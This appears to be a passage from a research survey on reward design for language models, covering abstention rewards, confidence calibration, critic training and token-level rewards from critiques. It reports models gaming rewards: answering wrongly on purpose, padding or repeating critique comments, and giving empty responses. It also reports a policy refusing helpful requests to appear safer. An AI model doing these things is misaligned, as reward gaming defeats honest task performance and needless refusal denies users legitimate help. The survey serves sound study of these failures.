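After training with Binary RAR, the 8-billion-parameter model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. On the PopQA questions it still attempted, its accuracy was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training, and on GPQA the same measure climbed 11.5 points to 60.9%. These figures imply that wrong answers on PopQA fell by 44.4 percentage points and right answers by only about 2.4, so nearly all the new abstentions on that test replaced mistakes. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on both tests, which shows that the model had not forgotten what it knew.

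At first sight this selectivity is surprising, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. A model that always abstained would score perfectly. The KL penalty, which ties the policy to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, helps to prevent this. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

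Right answers and abstentions both have $r = 1$, so training preserves the ratio between them, while wrong answers almost disappear. The trained model therefore abstains most on questions that the starting model was least likely to answer correctly. Suppose the starting model answers one question correctly in 60% of samples and abstains in 10%. After training, it would answer correctly 86% of the time and abstain 14% of the time. On another question, if it started with 2% correct answers and the same 10% abstentions, it would abstain 83% of the time after training.

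Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. In one ablation by Chen and colleagues, a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) led to very short, uninformative responses, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

Another binary reward had the opposite effect on abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", and abstention vanished. If a model samples one wrong answer and one abstention to a question, both score −1, so GRPO favors neither. If the abstention scores 0 instead, its advantage is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1.

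They also varied the abstention reward $a$ while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, so abstaining pays when $p$ is below $(1+a)/2$. The table applies this formula and gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions with the help of retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
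|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | Never | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Every run scored complete responses, yet abstention ranged from almost none to a third of all answers. Changing only the reward value can affect behaviour more than most of the changes in feedback unit studied in this field.

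The best reward for abstaining depends on how harmful mistakes are. Wei and colleagues prefer zero because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of zero abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The model trained with a reward of −1 was wrong almost every time.

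### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Abstention offers only a choice between answering and staying silent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write an answer followed by a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, their method, RLCR, gives the reward

$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right. At $p = 0.6$, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1.

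They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
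| Correctness and confidence (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training on mathematics instead gave a calibration error of 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness rewards alone. So one reward for the whole response was enough to teach the model to report its uncertainty, at least when the response contained a single answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose if the Brier term has too much weight. With a weight of $k$, an honest answer earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. If $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, this is −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. A deliberately wrong answer can't earn more when $k$ is 1 or less. Tan and colleagues found that models do exploit such rewards on real datasets, though only on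 some questions. They also constructed rewards that keep the right incentives but penalise either overconfidence or underconfidence less, and the trained models tended to err in the less penalised direction.

Long answers contain many claims, and a single number can't describe them all. An earlier method gave each text one reward, based on what a reader could learn from it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a text calibrated if it lets its reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 and had another model merge them into one summary, in which a claim that appeared in 90% of the samples would get a confidence of about 90%. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. The reward was the logarithm of the probability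 that the reader gave to the right answer after reading the text.

This reward penalises both bluffing and needless hedging. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's evidence favours the first with a probability of 60%, and the reader adopts whatever odds the text gives:

| Odds in the text | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 99% to 1% | −1.85 |
| 60% to 40% | −0.67 |
| 50% to 50% | −0.69 |

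The gap in score between giving an honest probability and giving an even split is small here, but it grows as the evidence gets stronger. At 90%, the honest answer scores −0.33 and the even split still scores −0.69. Band and colleagues found that their model was much better calibrated than models trained only for factuality, with similar accuracy, in both human and automated evaluations. The confidence statements were first attached to individual claims in the summaries, but reinforcement learning scored each text as a whole.

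### A separate confidence for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, ask the model for a confidence on every claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the question, then list its claims with a number beside each. The obvious way to train this is to apply a reward like Damani and colleagues' to each claim and add the results. With $z_k$ for whether claim $k$ is true and $p_k$ for its stated confidence, the joint reward is

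$$R=\sum_k\big[z_k+1-(z_k-p_k)^2-\epsilon\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. GRPO compares this total across sampled responses, which usually contain different claims. Suppose two responses have four claims each. The first has three true claims and one false one, and states 95% confidence in all four. The second has two true claims, with 95% confidence, and two false ones, with 10%. Before subtracting the fixed cost, the first response earns 6.09 and the second 5.98. Training therefore favours the response with blind confidence over the one that recognised its own errors, because an extra true claim is worth more than good calibration.

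When Liu and Wang trained with the joint reward, about 95% of the model's stated confidences exceeded 0.9. As true claims became more common, stating high confidence on every claim earned more reward on average.

Their alternative separates the two goals. For calibration, a larger model corrects the confidence statements in a sampled response to match whether each claim is true. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so the preference is almost entirely about confidence. A final GRPO stage rewards true claims and updates only the tokens that state them, so it doesn't directly train the confidence statements.

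The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false claims. AUROC is the chance that a random true claim has a higher confidence than a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing:

| Training | True claims | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, GRPO (best version) | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
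| Calibration only, GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Calibration only, DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Calibration by DPO, then factuality | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

The third row shows why calibration error alone is a poor measure of useful hedging. If 78% of claims are true, a model that states 78% on every claim has no calibration error, but those numbers don't help the reader find the false ones. GRPO lowered the error without improving AUROC, and DPO did the reverse.

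Separating the goals was not enough, since GRPO also failed when it trained only calibration. The gain came with the switch to DPO, which changed the algorithm and, at the same time, introduced matched pairs and a larger model's corrections to the confidence reasoning. The joint reward already included claim-level labels, but the pairs added a way to compare two confidence statements about the same claim. A version of GRPO that gave each confidence statement its own advantage would test the effect of the feedback unit more directly.

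The results on biographies were weaker. True claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang explain that the original model's calibration error looks good because the model was usually wrong and gave uniformly low confidence. That can't explain the original model's higher AUROC, because uniform confidence would give 0.5. Confidence was also measured differently for the two models, from token probabilities for the original and from written numbers for CURE. CURE's first two training stages had raised the calibration error to 0.438 before calibration training lowered it to 0.195, so much of the benefit of calibration training on this test came from reversing that earlier increase.

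The higher accuracy comes partly from omitting claims the model has already listed. CURE drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8 before writing the final answer. This filtering probably explains why calibration training alone raised the share of true claims on FactBench by 4.4 points, even though its training pairs didn't change the claims.

The reward in the factuality stage sets another threshold. A true claim adds $1-\epsilon$ to the reward and a false one subtracts $\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.6$ a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. At $\epsilon = 1$ even a claim that is certain to be true adds no reward, and the model left out more of the facts that a good answer should contain. Changing $\epsilon$ requires retraining, but a developer can change the confidence cutoff after training. The same model can therefore give a cautious answer to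 a medical question and a fuller one to a casual question, provided its confidence numbers distinguish true claims from false ones.

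## Training models to write critiques, and training on critiques

A written critique can name an error, quote it and explain it, which a single score can't do. For the whale answer, it might point out that whales don't lay eggs and that the answer never explains what makes an animal a mammal. Developers can train a model, called a critic, to write critiques, and they can use finished critiques as feedback for another model. When training a critic, they can score its final verdict, each comment or its judgment of each step. When using critiques to train another model, they have to decide which tokens of the response each comment should affect.

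### Rewarding a critic for its verdict or its comments

Many critics compare two responses, discuss their faults and end by naming the better one. If the reward depends only on that choice, a guess gets full reward half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a right choice came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the one a human annotator had written, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that the annotator left out.

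Their remedy adds a reward for the comments. A scoring model extracts the main points from both critiques and computes recall (the share of the human's points that the critic made) and precision (the share of the critic's points that the human made). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A wrong choice earns 0, a right choice earns 1, and a right choice with an F1 score above 0.5 earns a bonus.

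At first they used recall alone. Suppose the annotator made three points:

| Critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three comments, two of which match | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Twelve comments, three of which match | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Recall favours the second critique, so the critic learned to write far too many comments, which raised its training reward and lowered its test scores. In a preliminary test on 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, recall over all points had been the most accurate measure they tried, with 46 right against 45 for F1 on the main points. A measure's accuracy on existing critiques therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be hard to exploit once a model trains on it.

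Using F1 only delayed the problem. In longer runs, the critic kept repeating the same comment, its reward for comments rose, and its choices got worse. Repetition can raise F1 if the scoring model counts every copy as a match. Suppose the annotator made two points and the critic makes one of them plus two others, for an F1 of 0.40. If the critic writes the matching comment four times, precision rises from one third to two thirds and F1 rises to 0.57, which is enough to earn the bonus.

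Wang and colleagues therefore told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They also kept the rule that comments get no reward if the final choice is wrong. Without this rule, average accuracy over seven tests fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and without any reward for comments it fell to 61.6%. These averages are calculated from the individual test scores because the printed average for the full method, 64.8%, doesn't match them. They didn't test the repetition check separately.

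Rewarding comments also reduced generic praise. The critic trained only on its choices between responses relied on words such as "clear" and "comprehensive", and used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs. The critic also rewarded for its comments used 4,436, including more words that identify faults, such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". When each critic was used as the reward model for a policy, the policy trained with the comment-rewarded critic won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. Both policies were rewarded according to the critics' choices between responses, so feedback on comments helped by improving the critic, not by giving the policy a finer reward.

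The critic's own reward was also coarse, because GRPO gives the whole critique one advantage even though the scoring model compares individual points. This reinforces any invented fault in a mostly good critique along with the rest. Giving each comment its own advantage would show whether finer credit reduces such mistakes.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an earlier example of the same tension between recall and precision. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to review code by quoting passages and commenting on each. Contractors rated several qualities of each critique, but the reward model learned to predict only their overall rating, so during PPO the critic received a single score for all the comments in a critique.

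The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and the more likely it was to include a trivial complaint or an invented bug. After reinforcement learning, the critic was more cautious. Its comments were more often right, but on one set of naturally occurring bugs its critiques could be less complete than those of ChatGPT, which had trained with more compute. To adjust the balance without retraining, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

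$$\text{reward-model score} + b \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two quoted passages and another scores 1.5 with four. With a bonus of $b = 0.1$ per quoted passage, the first wins by 2.2 to 1.9, and with $b = 0.5$ the second wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Across the settings tested, the chosen critiques averaged between two and five quoted passages. Training the critic on a fixed bonus per comment would encourage padding, as training on summed step scores does. Here the bonus is used only to choose among finished critiques, so the critic never learns to exploit it.

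The best setting is unknown, because McAleese and colleagues didn't train a coding model on ratings that contractors made with the critic's help. They did find that contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the code, so they knew what a good critique should find. Critics trained without this data did much worse on automated tests. The researchers suspect that the reward model was worse because raters agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to look for. Inserting bugs improved the quality of the feedback without changing its unit. No run rewarded each comment separately, so the results don't show whether a finer unit would improve the trade-off.

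### Verdicts, step labels and written reasons

Rahman and colleagues compared three verifiers for mathematics, all fine-tuned from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One gives only a verdict on the solution, another labels each step first, and the third also writes a reason before each label. The error-finding score comes from ProcessBench, a test in which the verifier must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Policy accuracy is the average over three mathematics tests:

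| What the verifier writes | Error-finding score (F1) | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Not reported | 33.5% |
| Step labels, then verdict | 67.5 | 34.0% |
| Reasons and step labels, then verdict | 65.7 | 41.1% |

All three verifiers rewarded the policy by the final verdict alone. The experiment therefore varies what the verifier writes, while the policy always gets one reward per solution. (Rewards that used the step labels directly led the policy to split or merge steps.)

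Step labels without reasons added only half a point to the policy's accuracy. Adding reasons raised it by another 7.1 points, even though the verifier became slightly worse at finding errors. The true gain from reasons may be smaller. In the main results, on the same three tests, the two verifiers with step labels led to averages of 42.1% and 45.1%, a gap of 3 points. It is also unclear whether the reasons need to follow the steps. They give the verifier more text to work out its verdict, and a verifier that reasoned freely about the whole solution might do as well.

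The way they produced training labels allows a more controlled comparison of units. A larger model checked every solution 16 times, and the researchers kept one check that agreed with the majority, either on the final verdict or on every step. Selecting by step instead of by verdict raised the error-finding score from 66.6 to 67.5 for the verifier without reasons and from 65.0 to 65.7 for the verifier with reasons. Both selections drew on the same pool of checks, so the unit probably explains the difference, but the gains are small.

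### Turning a rewritten answer into token rewards

A critique used as feedback for another model must be converted into numbers. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a rewritten answer instead of comments. It trains a reward model on ordinary preference pairs to write the preferred response when given the rejected one, and to copy the preferred response when given that. Many edit-based token rewards need extra corrections, but this method gets both the original and corrected versions from existing data.

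Each token gets +1 until the response first differs from the rewrite. From the first differing token onwards, the reward model predicts each token from the response so far. The actual token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the rewrite of the whale answer replaces "lay eggs" with "bear calves". The four words "Whales breathe air. They" get +1 each, and "lay" gets −1. After "They lay", even a good reward model would probably predict "eggs", so that word gets 0, as does any later text that matches the predictions, and the total is 3. If the same false sentence came last, nine words would earn +1 before the error, and the total would be 8. The rule therefore appears to reward a model for making its mistakes later, but Zhou and colleagues didn't examine where errors ended up.

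They did run an unusually direct test of the unit. One policy got the token rewards, and another got their sum as a single reward for the whole response. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue summaries and on questions about safety. The utility score comes from a separate model that rates helpfulness, and the safety win rate is against the starting model:

| Training | Summary length | Utility score | Safety win rate |
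|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 146.7 | −2.65 | 50% |
| Ordinary reward model, one reward | 164.1 | −12.23 | 60% |
| Rewriting reward model, one reward | 144.2 | −8.22 | 64% |
| Rewriting reward model, token rewards | 145.0 | −4.03 | 81% |

The new reward model explains the shorter summaries, since token rewards changed their length by less than one unit. With ordinary RLHF, the policy became safer largely by refusing to help, which lowered its utility. Replacing the single reward per response with token rewards recovered much of that loss. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the new reward model alone raised the utility score only from −9.57 to −9.16, while token rewards raised it to −4.14.

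This is some of the best evidence that a finer unit can reduce unhelpful refusals, because the reward model and the total reward stay the same. However, the researchers repeated the evaluation but not the training, and they inferred refusals from utility scores instead of counting them. The summed reward is also a single large number, which PPO may handle poorly.

Reward values could still override the benefit of token feedback. When Zhou and colleagues kept the penalties but removed the positive rewards, the smaller model gave empty responses, which avoid every penalty, in 68.5% of cases and the larger one in 86%.

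### Turning comments into rewards for quoted text

*Text2Grad*, by a different team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), converts written critiques into token rewards. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique and quotes the passages that best show the response's strengths and weaknesses. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learns to write both the critique and the quotations. A program then finds each quotation in the response and gives +1 to every token in a good passage, −1 to every token in a poor one and 0 to the rest. PPO trains the policy on these rewards.

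Longer quotations therefore affect the reward more, as long segments did when Yin and colleagues gave every token the full reward. For the same mistake, quoting "lay eggs" subtracts 2 from the whale answer's reward, while quoting the whole sentence subtracts 8.

A critic also can't quote missing text. In one example, the critique notes that a summary omits an author's fear of rejection. The poor passages it quotes are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", but it doesn't call either one false. GPT-4o's instructions define poor passages partly as less important text that could be replaced with something better. The penalty for the omission therefore falls on other content, and the reward doesn't indicate what the policy should write instead.

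The table compares training methods on summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording follows a human-written one:

| Unit of reward | Basis of the labels | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Preferences | 0.262 |
| Sentence or clause | Factual checks | 0.254 |
| Quoted passages | GPT-4o, without reasoning first | 0.275 |
| Quoted passages | GPT-4o, with a critique first | 0.291 |
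| Most single tokens | Dense token labels | 0.196 |

Quoted passages scored best, but the labels changed along with the unit. The dense labels covered about 70% of tokens, including many function words that reveal little about quality, while quotations covered about 30%. The poor result for single tokens may therefore come from bad labels rather than the small unit.

Reasoning before quoting made a larger difference on other tasks. In programming, rewards based on quoted passages led to an average score of 66.1% with the reasoning and 59.2% without it, compared with 62.5% for ordinary PPO. On AlpacaEval, the three scores were 34.7, 28.6 and 32.4. On both tests, finer rewards without written reasoning did worse than a single score for the whole response.

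Wang and colleagues also varied how a quotation's reward spread over its tokens:

| Rewards within a quotation | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Equal for every token | 0.291 |
| Falling from 1 to 0.1 through the passage | 0.253 |
| Full for nouns and verbs, 0.2 for other words | 0.237 |

They attribute the losses to noisier credit. But the alternatives also lower the total reward. The falling weights, for instance, give a passage only 55% of its usual total, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. A fair test of the mapping would rescale the weights to keep each passage's total the same. With equal weights, replacing GPT-4o's feedback with human feedback gave 0.286, so the method doesn't depend on machine-written critiques.

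### Learning the critique itself, or the revised answer

Critique Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method by Yubo Wang, Xiang Yue and Wenhu Chen, trains a model to write a complete critique of a candidate answer to a question. It uses ordinary next-token prediction on the critique, so it doesn't need to map comments to tokens in the answer. For the whale answer, training would make "whales do not lay eggs" more likely as part of a critique, but would not directly change the probability of "lay eggs" in an answer. Any improvement in the model's answers has to come from what it learns by writing critiques.

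*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also works with complete texts. The model answers, receives a critique and tries again. Training then teaches it to produce the improved second answer without seeing the critique. The critique affects what the second answer says, but no rule links it to particular words in the first answer.

### Token-level targets from self-distillation

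Several methods from 2026 turn written feedback into token-level credit by scoring the same response twice. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model first answers normally. The same model then acts as its own teacher, with the feedback $c$ added to its prompt, and computes how likely it now finds each token of the original answer. The token's advantage is the change in log-probability:

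$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the comment about eggs lowers the probability of "lay" from 20% to 1%, that word gets −3.0. If "Whales" is as likely as before, it gets 0. In a programming example from the paper, the teacher correctly favoured replacing an unordered set with a dictionary that preserved order, although the feedback contained no solution.

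Any text can serve as $c$, including compiler errors and reference answers. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses a list of criteria for a good response. The choice matters because the advantage measures every effect the text has on the model's wording, including effects unrelated to errors.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback for a student model with 1.7 billion parameters: a reference solution to the mathematics problem, and a critique by a larger model that followed the student's solution step by step, copying the correct steps and replacing the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 35.8% with critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO using a single right-or-wrong reward.

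In their examples, the reference solution gave negative advantages to almost every token, even in a correct answer, because its wording and notation differed from the student's. The critique raised the probability of the correct steps and lowered it sharply around the error, but this depended on the critique copying the student's wording. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, the step's tokens still got negative advantages, because the teacher no longer had the student's wording in its prompt.

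Both kinds of self-distillation update single tokens, so the 5.3-point difference between them comes from the content and form of the feedback, or from chance. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint on those same problems. The larger gap with GRPO can't be attributed to the unit of feedback either, since the model trained with GRPO was never given a solution or a critique.

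A second study supports their doubts about reference solutions. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found that a teacher with the reference solution in its prompt didn't reliably locate the student's errors when it only scored tokens, but could find them if it wrote a critique first. This resembles the ScalePRM result, in which written reasons made a verdict more useful. The training evidence covers only 320 puzzles and 100 steps, and the critic always had the reference solution.

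*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested the critique's role in scoring more directly. Its method rewrites a response from a chosen point onward, then has a teacher score the new tokens given the critique. The researchers compared pairs of 64-token continuations, one that continued an error and one that corrected it. Without the critique, the teacher's scores barely differed between the two. Removing the critique from the scoring stage lowered accuracy by 1.19 points. The method also made responses longer, which accounts for part of its gain, but the critique still helped when response length was equal.

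These ablations change the text given to the teacher, but the update remains token by token. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of the feedback unit in self-distillation, although the experiment would be simple. Researchers could compute the token advantages from a critique, then replace each one with the average over its sentence or over the whole response. The critique, the teacher and the total advantage would stay the same, so any difference in length, refusals or remaining errors would come from the unit.
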